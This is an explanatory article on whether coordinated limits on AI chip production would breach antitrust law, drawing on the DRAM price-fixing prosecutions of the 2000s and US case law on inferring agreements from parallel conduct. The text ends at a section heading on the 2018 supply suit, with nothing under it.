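# Antitrust exposure of coordinated chip output limits and the DRAM price-fixing precedent

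## What a chip output limit is and why competition law applies

A chip output limit is a ceiling on how many semiconductors of a given kind producers may make in a period. Some proposals for slowing AI development would have governments set such a limit for the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. Here, an AI chip cap means a binding government limit on how many advanced AI chips the world's producers may make in a period, and a quota is one producer's share of that total.

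A chip output limit could violate competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. One of the main purposes of that law is to stop rival producers from agreeing to make less, because buyers then pay more. Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) both pleaded guilty in the 2000s to fixing the price of DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers, and both now make the memory used alongside AI processors. Whether a limit on AI chips would be lawful depends mostly on who sets it and how the producers come to follow it, and much less on the number chosen.

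### The proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most explicit quota scheme. Authorities would first define which chips count as high-performance, using measures such as computing density and memory bandwidth. The United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would allocate production quotas to their own manufacturers and coordinate the totals through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. If it exceeded its quota or falsified its figures, it could face fines, lose the licence or lose access to essential inputs such as lithography machines. Inspectors would check production records against factory output and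 shipping data.

The paper names two models: the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances, and OPEC, through which oil-exporting states coordinate their output. Legally, these are very different precedents, because an American drug manufacturer follows a regulator's order, while OPEC is an agreement among sellers that are sovereign states.

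A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, takes a looser approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let AI chip production continue wherever inspectors can track the chips from fabrication to installation, and would halt it at any plant where tracking is not feasible. The treaty's governing Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, could also limit total annual production. Such a limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that would help a country race ahead after leaving the treaty. The provision does not specify how producers would divide the total. The commentary on the draft keeps a complete ban on new AI chips as the alternative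 if monitoring proves infeasible.

Three of the same researchers describe a plan based on that alternative in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). Under their "Chip Production Moratorium", governments would pause the manufacture of new AI computing hardware worldwide. The researchers favour it partly because rival states could verify that a factory has stopped more easily than they could verify what a working data centre is computing.

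Caps are a minority idea even among people who want binding international limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, the quota scheme and the draft treaty. Their comparison covers technical feasibility and expressly excludes legal and commercial obstacles.

### The producers

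Few companies would have to comply with a chip output limit. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, which are the main processors in AI chips. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. China's domestic supply chain is much smaller but produces some notable AI chips.

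The memory in question is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took an estimated 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). These figures add up to 101 because of rounding. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export data to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, as reported in 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

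This concentration makes a cap look practicable, since inspectors would have only a handful of factories to watch, but it would also make collusion easy to organise. Legal exposure varies along the chain. The main American prohibition applies to agreements between independent firms, so if TSMC alone decided to build fewer production lines, there would be no agreement with a rival to challenge. In HBM, a maker that cut back alone would risk losing customers to the other two, so a lasting private limit would almost have to rest on some understanding among the three.

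### Why limiting output counts as fixing a price

An agreement among sellers to supply less has much the same effect as an agreement to charge more, because customers bid up the price when supply is short and buy less when the price rises. The classic judicial explanation is Judge Posner's 1984 opinion in *General Leaseways, Inc. v. National Truck Leasing Association*, which involved an association that kept its roughly 130 local truck-leasing firms out of one another's territories. Posner reasoned that, with exceptions not relevant to the case, "raising price, reducing output, and dividing markets have the same anticompetitive effects".

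To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose chipmakers sell one million AI chips a year at $10,000 each, for revenue of $10 billion, and each chip costs $6,000 to make. Suppose also that demand has a constant elasticity of 0.8, so a 1 percent price rise reduces the quantity bought by about 0.8 percent. Price is then proportional to quantity raised to the power −1/0.8, or −1.25.

If the makers cut output by 30 percent, the price rises by a factor of 0.7^(−1.25), or about 1.56, to roughly $15,600 per chip. They sell 300,000 fewer chips, but revenue rises by a factor of 0.7 × 1.56, or about 1.09, to about $10.9 billion. Costs fall from $6 billion to $4.2 billion, and profit rises from $4 billion to about $6.7 billion. If the makers had instead agreed only on a price of $15,600, customers would have bought about 700,000 chips, and the outcome would have been the same for everyone.

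The cut can raise profit even if revenue falls. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same reduction raises the price by only 27 percent and lowers revenue by 11 percent, but profit still grows to about $4.7 billion because the makers save the cost of the chips they no longer produce. In lecture notes for a Georgetown University antitrust course, Collins (2026) calls the difference between monopoly and competitive profits the monopoly rent, a return on artificial scarcity.

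The memory market is a recent example of how much sellers can earn when supply is short. SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328 percent higher than a year earlier, and its operating margin was 80 percent (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business*). Demand had also risen steeply, so the figures do not isolate the effect of short supply, and large profits alone are not evidence of an agreement.

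The example also shows why private output limits tend to break down. At $15,600, a maker earns $9,600 on each additional chip instead of $4,000, so every participant has a strong reason to secretly exceed its share. A cartel therefore needs a way to monitor its members and punish cheats. An AI chip cap would provide both through inspectors, audited records and fines. Producers could welcome that, which is one reason for competition authorities to examine closely who asked for a cap and who negotiated its terms.

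### Section 1 and the per se rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Read literally, this would outlaw much ordinary business, but courts have long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. They usually judge reasonableness under the "rule of reason", weighing a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits in the relevant market.

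Courts skip the weighing for some agreements. Under the per se rule, price fixing and bare output limits among rivals are illegal without proof of harm. A legal treatise chapter, *Concerted Actions*, lists conspiracies to fix prices, bids, output or markets together as "the supreme evil of antitrust". The U.S. Department of Justice's guide for investigators, *Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023), has no separate heading for output limits, but it defines price fixing to include any agreement among competitors that affects the ultimate price.

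There is an exception for products that could not exist without some cooperation among rivals. In 1984 the Supreme Court considered a National Collegiate Athletic Association rule that capped how many football games each college could license for television. As Posner recounts, the Court described the rule as a limit on output but still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league needs agreed restraints to offer games at all. The association lost even under that standard. Chipmakers would struggle to use this reasoning because Nvidia's processors and Samsung's memory reach the market without any agreement among competitors about how many to make.

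The elements of the crime leave producers little room to argue that they limited output to protect the public from dangerous AI. Prosecutors must show that the conspiracy existed, that the defendant knowingly joined it, and that it had a connection to interstate or foreign commerce. The U.S. Department of Justice does not accept as a defence that the agreement prevented cutthroat competition, produced reasonable prices, caused no loss or failed altogether. A defendant could argue that a limit meant to avert a catastrophe is not the kind of bare restraint the per se rule was made for, and ask the court to weigh it under the rule of reason. But a sincere safety limit would look identical from outside to a cynical one, with the same cut in output and the same rise in prices and profits.

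Other countries treat agreements to limit output in much the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, includes agreements among competitors to "establish output restrictions or quotas" in its definition of a hard core cartel. In a survey reported by the OECD (2025), all 38 respondents (37 countries and the European Union) confirmed that they prohibit such cartels without requiring proof of actual harm to the market.

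### Who can bring a case

The same agreement can lead to a criminal prosecution, a civil action by the government and private lawsuits, in sequence or at the same time. The statute does not distinguish criminal violations from civil ones. According to the treatise chapter *Criminal Antitrust Enforcement*, the Justice Department has a long-standing policy of seeking indictments only for hard core per se agreements, and an output limit among rivals is one. Individuals face up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million, and corporations face fines of up to $100 million. *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals* adds that a court may instead impose a fine of up to twice the gain or twice the loss from the offence, which could far exceed $100 million in a market as large as AI chips. An invitation to collude that a rival turns down does not violate Section 1, though prosecutors may be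 able to charge it as wire fraud or attempted monopolisation.

In a civil action, the government can ask a court to order the conduct to stop, and can claim damages when its own agencies overpaid. Private buyers can also sue, and can use a criminal conviction as initial proof that the defendant broke the law. If they win, they receive treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. In the illustrative case above, customers overpaid by about $5,600 on each of 700,000 chips, a loss of about $3.9 billion. Treble damages would be $11.8 billion, more than the makers' entire revenue for the year.

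Many people who bear the cost of a chip cartel never buy directly from a chipmaker. Someone who buys a laptop pays for its memory through the computer's manufacturer and perhaps a shop, and is an indirect purchaser. Since the Supreme Court decided *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* in 1977, federal antitrust law has generally reserved damages for direct purchasers. Many states let indirect purchasers recover damages under state law, so chip cases tend to produce parallel claims by computer makers and consumers.

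### Three ways a limit could come about

In the simplest case, producers agree among themselves to limit output. If the three HBM makers agreed to hold next year's shipments at this year's level, the per se rule would clearly apply, whatever they believed about AI. Dividing the total into shares would increase their legal exposure, because allocating a market among rivals is itself a recognised offence.

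Producers might also agree to limit output at a government's urging. A ministry that lacks the votes for a statute, or wants to act quickly, could call the companies together and ask them to do so. The elements of the offence do not depend on who proposed the agreement. Official encouragement may well make that government's prosecutors reluctant to bring charges, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or authorities in other countries.

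Finally, a government may order the limit. Each company then follows a limit set by a regulator and needs no understanding with its rivals. The OECD's definition of a hard core cartel excludes arrangements that a country's law requires or exempts, although the OECD urges governments to keep only exemptions that are indispensable for a specific, overriding policy objective. The order would not cover a private agreement to cut output further. If producers each received a quota of 100,000 chips and then agreed among themselves to make only 90,000, the additional cut of 10,000 each would be the work of a private cartel.

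The quota scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues could fall on either side of this line. If governments allocate the quotas by law, each manufacturer is following an order. If the "Chip Producers Alliance" is instead a group of companies that meet to divide the total, its members would be making the kind of agreement that Section 1 forbids. Government approval would protect them only if a statute or legal doctrine gave it that effect.

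## The DRAM price-fixing prosecutions of the 2000s

Between 1998 and 2002, most of the world's large DRAM makers secretly coordinated the prices they quoted to major computer manufacturers. American prosecutors began serving subpoenas in June 2002. Infineon, Hynix, Samsung and Elpida later pleaded guilty to violating Section 1, and the European Commission fined those four and several other producers in 2010. The American charges cover April 1999 to June 2002 for most of the companies, but start in July 1999 for Infineon. The European case covers conduct from July 1998.

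The DRAM prosecutions are the obvious precedent for any agreement among chipmakers. Samsung, SK hynix (then Hynix) and Micron, which now make nearly all HBM, all took part in the cartel. However, the prosecutions were over prices, while an AI chip cap would limit quantities.

### How the cartel worked

A computer maker could buy nearly identical memory chips from several suppliers and use one supplier's quote to bargain for a lower price from another. The cartel aimed to stop six large customers in the United States from doing this: Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway.

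The U.S. Department of Justice described the method in its *Information* against Elpida, a criminal charge filed without a grand jury indictment. Employees of rival producers discussed in meetings and conversations what each would charge particular customers. They agreed on price levels, and each company then quoted those customers prices that matched the agreement. Afterwards the companies exchanged information on their actual sales to these customers to check whether the others had kept to the agreement.

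Much of the price coordination was routine office work. In *Collusion Along the Learning Curve* (2016), Danial Asmat, an economist in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division writing in a personal capacity, reconstructed the cartel from court records. He reports that mid-level managers told their sales representatives to contact their counterparts at rival firms before quoting prices to major customers. Emails documented many of these exchanges, and one referred to a shared spreadsheet of different firms' price targets.

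Choon Yub Choi, a marketing and sales manager at Hynix's German subsidiary, admitted in a *Plea Agreement* (2006) with the U.S. Department of Justice that he passed rivals' pricing information to his superiors, knowing that Hynix would use it to set minimum prices for its American customers. Heinrich Florian, Infineon's vice president for marketing and logistics, was responsible for recommending minimum prices to the company's Memory Products Board, according to his own *Plea Agreement* with the department. Dae Soo Kim, Hynix's worldwide head of sales and marketing, also pleaded guilty.

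Prosecutors alleged that the companies exchanged sales data to monitor and enforce their agreements. However, Asmat found no identified instance of cheating on the agreements in the court record, and no detailed account of how the companies detected or punished it.

The cartel also broke down for much of 2001. In Asmat's chronology, which follows the economist Roger Noll, the companies began talking because they had too much manufacturing capacity. They cooperated to raise prices from the second quarter of 1999 until early 2001. From April to November 2001, which Asmat calls the "Kill Hynix" phase, the other companies cut prices to drive Hynix out of the market. State-owned banks rescued Hynix, and the companies resumed fixing prices until the subpoenas arrived.

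DRAM prices often fell even when manufacturers colluded. In its *Plea Agreement* (2005) with the U.S. Department of Justice, Hynix admitted that the conspirators sometimes agreed only to slow a price decline, with varying success, and at other times agreed on increases and were able to impose them. Both kinds of agreement were criminal. A customer whose memory bill falls by 10 percent has still overpaid if competition would have cut it by 20 percent.

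The rigged sale to Sun Microsystems, a server maker, worked differently because Sun bought memory by auction. In March 2002 it invited bids for one lot of one-gigabyte memory modules. Elpida and another producer agreed to divide the lot and submitted complementary bids, which they had arranged in advance to carry out the plan. The U.S. Department of Justice charged this as a second, separate conspiracy. It later charged an Elpida sales executive with coordinating bids in a December 2001 Sun auction as well.

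### Penalties in the United States

The investigation produced its first corporate conviction in October 2004 and three more over the next year and a half. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Elpida Memory Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty for Participating in DRAM Price-Fixing* (2006) lists the results up to November 2006.

| Company | Guilty plea | Corporate fine | Executives' prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
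| Infineon (Germany) | October 2004 | $160 million | Four executives, 4 to 6 months |
| Hynix (South Korea) | May 2005 | $185 million | Four executives, 5 to 8 months |
| Samsung (South Korea) | November 2005 | $300 million | Four executives, 7 to 8 months |
| Elpida (Japan) | Agreed January 2006 | $84 million | One executive, 7 months |
| Micron (United States) | No charge | None | None for price fixing |

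The corporate fines add up to $729 million. Each executive in the table also paid, or agreed to pay, $250,000, which brought the total to more than $731 million. At the time, only one other criminal antitrust investigation of a single industry by the department had resulted in higher total fines.

Prosecutors had charged 17 individuals by then. Besides the 13 executives in the table, they had indicted two more from Samsung and one from Hynix's American subsidiary, Gary Swanson, whose case went to trial in 2007. The remaining defendant, Micron regional sales manager Alfred Censullo, pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for withholding and altering documents demanded by a grand jury. He served six months of home detention. Agence France-Presse later reported that six Samsung executives were sent to prison (*EU Fines Samsung, Infineon, Toshiba and Others for Operating a Cartel*, IndustryWeek,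 2010). The table shows four, so at least two more must have received prison terms after November 2006.

A company's guilty plea did not protect all of its staff. In its *Plea Agreement* (2005) with Samsung, the U.S. Department of Justice promised not to prosecute the company's employees over the conspiracy in return for Samsung's cooperation, but it excluded seven people by name. The agreements with Hynix, Infineon and Elpida had similar exclusions. Most of the executives who went to prison were foreign citizens working for foreign companies, and they agreed not to contest American jurisdiction.

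The prison sentences were short even compared with the three-year maximum at the time. The maximum for the same offense is now ten years.

### Leniency and Micron

Cartels are hard to detect because everyone who knows about them has a reason to keep quiet, so leniency programmes reward members for reporting them. In the United States, the first company to report a cartel can avoid prosecution if it cooperates fully, and its cooperating employees can be protected too. Companies that come forward later can still get a lower fine, but they normally have to plead guilty.

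Micron took this route and received leniency. Prosecutors never charged it with price fixing, although some summaries of the case wrongly list it among the companies that pleaded guilty. Micron also revealed the cartel to the European Commission in 2002 and obtained immunity there.

The order in which companies reported the cartel could greatly affect their European fines. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010), the press release that announced its decision, Micron received immunity, which eliminated its fine. Infineon received a 45 percent reduction for cooperating, Hynix 27 percent, and Samsung, Elpida and NEC 18 percent each. Toshiba, Mitsubishi and Nanya received no reduction under the leniency rules.

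Leniency would also threaten a secret agreement among today's three HBM makers, because each would know that either of the others could report the agreement first and leave the remaining two to face the penalties. Confessing would still carry some risk, because private buyers can sue even a company that receives leniency.

### How prosecutors calculated the fines

U.S. federal sentencing guidelines set the base fine for a company in a price-fixing cartel at 20 percent of its sales of the affected product during the conspiracy. That rate is based on the assumption that price fixing yields an average gain of 10 percent of the selling price, doubled because buyers lose more than the cartel gains. The American Antitrust Institute (2014), a nonprofit that has campaigned for higher cartel fines, notes that the fixed percentage is meant to spare courts the time and expense of calculating the actual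 gain or loss.

The court then multiplies the base fine by a factor that depends on the company's culpability score. Every company starts with five points. It gains points if senior staff took part in the crime or tolerated it, with more points for larger companies, and loses points for cooperating and accepting responsibility. The score determines the minimum and maximum multiplier.

The calculations for Samsung come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Sentencing Memorandum* (2005), and those for Elpida come from the department's *United States and Elpida Memory, Inc.'s Joint Sentencing Memorandum* (2006).

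| Step | Samsung | Elpida |
|---|---|---|
| Affected sales | $1.2 billion | $425 million |
| Base fine (20 percent) | $240 million | $85 million |
| Starting score | 5 | 5 |
| Added for involvement | 5 | 3 |
| Deducted for cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 2 | 2 |
| Final score | 8 | 6 |
| Multipliers | 1.6 to 3.2 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Fine range | $384 million to $768 million | $102 million to $204 million |
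| Agreed fine | $300 million | $84 million |

Both companies paid less than the minimum because they helped the investigation. Samsung agreed to provide documents and employees from outside the United States, where American subpoenas could not reach them. Elpida's figure includes sales by NEC and Hitachi, which founded Elpida and sold DRAM separately until March 2001. NEC and Hitachi avoided charges by signing cooperation agreements.

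Hynix's fine reflects its weak finances. The sentencing guidelines called for more than $185 million on affected sales of $839 million, and prosecutors were willing to recommend a reduction for cooperation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Hynix could not have afforded even the reduced amount. The government accepted $185 million, payable over five years without interest, because a larger fine could have endangered the company's survival.

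The basic limit on a corporate fine was then $10 million, a tenth of today's limit, so the government relied on the alternative limit of twice the conspirators' total gain or the victims' total loss. To justify Samsung's $300 million fine, it had to be able to show a gain or loss of at least $150 million. Samsung agreed not to dispute that figure for the purposes of its plea, and no court tested it.

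The formula would produce far larger fines for AI chips. In the earlier example, the makers cut output by 30 percent and then had combined sales of about $10.9 billion a year. If all of those sales counted as affected American commerce, the base fine would be about $2.2 billion, and Samsung's multipliers would raise it to between $3.5 billion and $7 billion. The cut added about $2.7 billion to the makers' annual profit.

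### The European decision

On 19 May 2010, almost eight years after the cartel ended, the European Commission fined nine companies a total of about €331 million. A tenth company, Micron, paid nothing. Samsung received the largest fine, €145.7 million, followed by Infineon with €56.7 million and Hynix with €51.5 million. Elpida, NEC and Hitachi together owed about €41.3 million, some of it jointly. Toshiba owed €17.6 million, Mitsubishi €16.6 million and the Taiwanese producer Nanya €1.8 million.

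The companies coordinated through a network of mostly one-to-one contacts. According to the European Commission, they shared secret information and used it to coordinate price levels and quotations for major computer and server makers in the European Economic Area.

This was the Commission's first settlement in a cartel case. Under a procedure introduced in 2008, companies that acknowledge their part in an infringement receive a 10 percent reduction in their fines, and the Commission can finish the case with less paperwork. Brankin's *The First Cases Under the Commission's Cartel Settlement Procedure* describes three rounds of meetings over six months, which the Commission apparently initiated. The settlement discount was added to any reduction for leniency. Infineon's two discounts totaled 55 percent and cut its fine from €126 million to €56.7 million.

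American and European authorities each fined Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida for the harm to their own markets. NEC and Hitachi avoided prosecution in the United States but were still fined in Europe. An AI chip cap that gave producers immunity only under American law would likewise leave them exposed to penalties elsewhere.

### Claims by buyers and states

The criminal fines went to the government and did not compensate buyers. In each corporate plea agreement, prosecutors said they would not seek restitution because private lawsuits were already under way and could yield a multiple of the actual damages.

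Some large customers negotiated their own settlements. When Infineon pleaded guilty, it said it had settled, or was about to settle, with the affected computer makers, according to EE Power's *Infineon Technologies Admits to Price Fixing*. Other companies that had bought DRAM directly from the makers brought a federal class action and recovered about $326 million in settlements. Indirect purchasers and state attorneys general settled their claims for about another $310 million. Foreign buyers also tried to sue in the United States, which raised the separate question of how far American law reaches.

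Some disputes lasted much longer. Oracle, which had acquired Sun Microsystems, sued Micron over purchases made between 1998 and 2002. The economic consultancy CRA prepared expert reports on liability and damages. In its own account, *Oracle America, Inc. v. Micron Technology, Inc*, CRA says its analysis attributed DRAM prices to industry cycles, production costs and the mix of products purchased, not to the alleged conspiracy. The plaintiffs settled a few days after the reports were filed. A consultancy's account of its own success is weak evidence about the cartel's effect, but DRAM prices do rise and fall sharply without collusion, so comparing prices before and during a cartel can be misleading.

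### How much the cartel raised prices

No court established an overall overcharge, and the best available estimates are of the cartel's effect on output. Asmat used quarterly shipments from 1997 to 2011 to compare 11 cartel members with smaller producers outside the cartel. If the cartel worked, its members should have produced less relative to the outsiders while it was active than in competitive periods. The comparison controlled for demand for personal computers, each firm's manufacturing experience and the shift of production to newer chips.

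The effect was clear only for 16-megabit chips, the oldest of the three main types. Members' output of these chips fell by up to 46 percent relative to outsiders'. Outsiders probably expanded to fill part of the gap, so members may have cut production by less than that. Assuming that members' cuts and outsiders' expansion each accounted for half of the relative fall, Asmat estimated that total output of 16-megabit chips fell by between 3.1 and 24.6 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). For the newer 64-megabit and 128-megabit chips, the change in members' output was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

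Asmat's explanation is that chipmakers learn by producing. Each chip made helps engineers reduce defects and so lowers future costs, and this learning is fastest when a design is new. A company that restricts output of a new chip therefore gives up current sales and falls behind in reducing costs, which makes cheating on the agreement more attractive. Market shares in 128-megabit chips are consistent with some cheating. The first firms to make a new type of chip usually remain among its largest producers, but this pattern was much weaker for 128-megabit chips than for the others Asmat compared.

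The direct purchasers' economic expert, who had access to confidential cost data, estimated the effect on the whole industry. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in output was 0.8 to 13.6 percent.

These results give a rough estimate of the overcharge. Two earlier studies cited by Asmat put the elasticity of demand for DRAM near 1, which makes price roughly inversely proportional to quantity. A 0.8 percent cut in output would therefore raise prices by about 0.8 percent, and a 13.6 percent cut would raise them by about 16 percent. For 16-megabit chips alone, Asmat's interval implies an increase of 3 to 33 percent. Market prices for those chips rose by as much as 25 percent during the cartel's first phase, while prices for the newer types fell.

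The sentencing papers allow a rough check. The $150 million gain or loss needed to support Samsung's fine is about 6 percent of the roughly $2.5 billion in combined affected sales of Samsung, Hynix and Elpida. Including Infineon's and Micron's sales would lower the percentage. The cartel may therefore have raised prices by several percent on average, but the range is too wide to support a single figure.

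A cartel in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could do more damage than the DRAM cartel did. Between 1998 and 2002, firms outside the DRAM cartel supplied about a quarter of 16-megabit chips and could increase output when the cartel restricted its own. Today's three HBM makers have almost no outside competition.

### Whether the prosecutions covered production limits

The criminal cases concerned prices and, for Sun, bids. None of the four corporate guilty pleas was for agreeing to restrict production. In the price-fixing charge against Elpida, the U.S. Department of Justice listed discussing prices, agreeing on them, issuing matching quotations and exchanging sales information. The department did not mention factory output, capacity or inventories. The plea agreements with Infineon, Hynix and Samsung described a conspiracy whose primary purpose was to fix the prices charged to certain computer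 makers. The European Commission's announcement also referred only to prices and quotations. The announcement is a weaker guide to everything the companies did because the case was settled, and settlements lead to shorter decisions than contested cases.

Samsung's plea agreement is an even clearer sign that the convictions did not depend on reduced output. In the statement of facts supporting the plea, the U.S. Department of Justice accepted that Samsung had substantially added capacity and expanded production during the conspiracy. A company can commit the offence by fixing the prices it quotes to six customers, even if it makes more chips every year.

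According to Asmat, cartel members communicated about production volumes and inventories as well as prices, and senior executives met in person to discuss reducing supply. The buyers' civil class-action complaint quoted an email about an agreement to push DRAM up to $3 a chip by "stopping dumping". It also cited a September 2001 conversation, during the attempt to drive out Hynix, in which executives of two other companies discussed what Hynix would do if it received new money. According to one message, "they would consider taking supply out of the market if others do the same".

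This evidence shows that the companies discussed supply, but the civil claims settled without a verdict on whether they made a binding agreement to cut it. The lack of a criminal charge over output does not show that there was no such agreement. Prosecutors already had emails and cooperating witnesses on prices, and proving an agreement on output as well would have been extra work that a conviction did not require. In return for the guilty pleas, prosecutors also gave up the right to bring further charges over any DRAM conspiracy involving "production or sale", wording broad enough to include output limits.

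A private agreement to limit chip production would be illegal even if the DRAM prosecutions had never happened, under the general rule that rivals may not agree to restrict output. The prosecutions are not direct authority on output caps, and guilty pleas are limited as legal precedents because the companies gave up the chance to argue contested points and to appeal. But the cases do show that American prosecutors were willing to pursue the leading memory makers, imprison foreign executives and demand fines of a fifth or more of affected sales.

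The cases provide even less guidance on a limit imposed by law. No government had ordered the DRAM makers to coordinate, so the courts did not have to decide whether such an order would have protected them. State-owned banks kept Hynix in business, but their rescue did not require anyone to fix prices.

Under an AI chip cap, the closest parallel to the DRAM case would be sales staff sharing prices with rivals after the government had set the quotas. With total supply fixed, customers would compete for scarce chips, and each producer would want to know what its rivals were charging. If HBM makers compared the prices they planned to quote Nvidia, they would be repeating the conduct to which Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty, and a law that limited only the number of chips would give them no defence. Reporting output confidentially to a regulator would be quite different from the DRAM makers'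 practice of giving one another sales figures. But if the regulator passed each company's figures on to its competitors, it would give them the information they needed to police a price agreement.

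## When parallel production cuts count as an illegal agreement

Prosecutors in the DRAM cases of the 2000s had emails, cooperating witnesses and guilty pleas, but the buyers who later sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron over memory supply had no direct evidence of an agreement. They asked the courts to infer one from the fact that the three companies had held back output at about the same time while prices rose sharply.

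American courts do not infer an agreement just because rivals cut production at the same time. Rivals often make the same move because each is watching the others, and this "conscious parallelism" is lawful in itself. A plaintiff without direct evidence of an agreement therefore needs "plus factors", which are facts beyond the parallel conduct that suggest the rivals agreed to it first.

The rulings in two class actions depended on plus factors and had opposite results. The 2018 supply suit concerned limits on DRAM supply in 2016–2018. A federal court in California found the plus factors too weak, and an appeals court agreed in 2022. In the 2026 supply suit, *Garciaguirre v. Samsung*, a different judge of the same California court ruled on 14 November 2026 that the plaintiffs had alleged enough for the case to continue. The plaintiffs have not proved an illegal agreement in either case.

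### Why parallel conduct is lawful

The owners of two petrol stations on opposite corners of a junction can arrive at the same high price without communicating. One raises the price, the other sees the sign and follows, and both earn more. Their customers may pay as much as a cartel would have charged.

Judge Jeffrey White, who dismissed the 2018 supply suit, accepted that parallel production cuts can do the same harm as an agreement. In his November 2020 order, published on FindLaw as *In re: Dynamic Random Access Memory (DRAM) Indirect Purchaser Litigation*, he explained that the law permits conscious parallelism because courts have no remedy for it. A judge can order rivals to stop making agreements, but would have to set their prices to stop them from reacting to one another.

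Output can fall in the same way. In the earlier example, makers sell one million chips a year at $10,000 each, each chip costs $6,000 to produce, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. Suppose a leading maker sells half of the chips and two smaller makers sell a quarter each, roughly the shares of Samsung, Micron and SK hynix in DRAM in 2016. Each maker can either keep its output steady or cut it by 10 percent.

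| Who cuts output | Leader's yearly profit | Each smaller maker's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Only the leader | $1,957 million | $1,087 million |
| All three | $2,127 million | $1,064 million |

If the leader cuts alone, it loses $43 million a year and will probably go back to full output. The smaller makers would prefer that it keep cutting alone, because they would then sell just as many chips at a higher price. If they also cut, each earns $23 million less than if the leader cut alone, but $64 million more than before anyone cut. So if the smaller makers expect the leader to reverse its cut unless they follow, following is the profitable choice even if nobody has promised anything.

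The temptation to cheat is the same as in a cartel. One smaller maker could earn about $1,133 million a year by returning to full output for as long as the other two tolerated it and kept holding back. An explicit agreement would reduce that temptation and the risk the leader takes by cutting first.

### What a plaintiff must allege

The Supreme Court set the current test in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), in an opinion by Justice Souter. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued four regional telephone companies, which together controlled at least 90 percent of local service in the 48 contiguous states. The subscribers alleged that the companies had agreed to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of one another's territories. Their evidence was that all four had behaved this way.

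The companies asked the court to dismiss the case before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The subscribers lost because each telephone company had its own reasons to behave as it did. A 1996 statute required each company to share its network with newcomers at wholesale rates, which gave it good reason to resist them. The companies had also started as regional monopolies and were used to staying in their own territories.

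Under Souter's test, a plaintiff must allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, not just conceivable. A case may continue even if the judge thinks the plaintiff will probably fail to prove it. But parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough. A complex and historically unprecedented change in pricing structure would be enough, for example, if several competitors made it at the same time for no other discernible reason.

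The reasoning relied heavily on the cost of discovery. Souter cited a report that discovery accounts for as much as 90 percent of litigation costs when the parties use it actively, and warned that the expense could push defendants to settle weak cases. But the records of a secret agreement are usually in the defendants' files, which plaintiffs cannot see until discovery begins.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, added detail to the test for an illegal agreement in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015). Bea wrote the majority opinion and Pregerson wrote the dissent. Guitar Center, the largest American retailer of musical instruments, had pressed five manufacturers to set minimum prices at which shops could advertise their guitars and amplifiers, and all five did. Customers claimed that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves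 to adopt these policies.

Bea's majority opinion defined plus factors as economic actions and outcomes that are largely inconsistent with independent conduct but largely consistent with explicit coordination. That definition excludes much of what plaintiffs usually offer as evidence. A shared motive to raise prices does not qualify, because every company would like higher prices, and neither does attending the same trade meetings, since trade associations have legitimate purposes.

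Acting against one's own interest can be evidence of an agreement, but only in extreme cases. In a concentrated market, one firm can raise its price and wait to see whether the others follow, as long as it can easily lower the price again if they don't. Bea called this "follow the leader". It is no longer a good explanation when acting alone would be "so perilous in the absence of advance agreement" that no reasonable firm would try it. The guitar makers had taken no such risk. Guitar Center gave each of them an independent reason to adopt the policy by promising large orders in return, and they adopted their policies over several years.

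Bea contrasted this with a 2010 case from another appeals court, in which four companies controlled 90 percent of text messaging in the United States. The plaintiffs in that case, which survived dismissal, alleged that the companies replaced their complicated and differing price structures with a uniform one all at once, then raised prices by a third.

In dissent, Pregerson objected that the majority had rejected the plus factors one by one instead of considering them together. He also thought it unfair to fault the customers for not knowing the exact terms and dates of confidential policies before they had full discovery. His first objection has some force, because facts that are ambiguous individually can be convincing in combination. But those facts must at least suggest an agreement, and even several signs that a market has few sellers do not.

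### The 2018 supply suit

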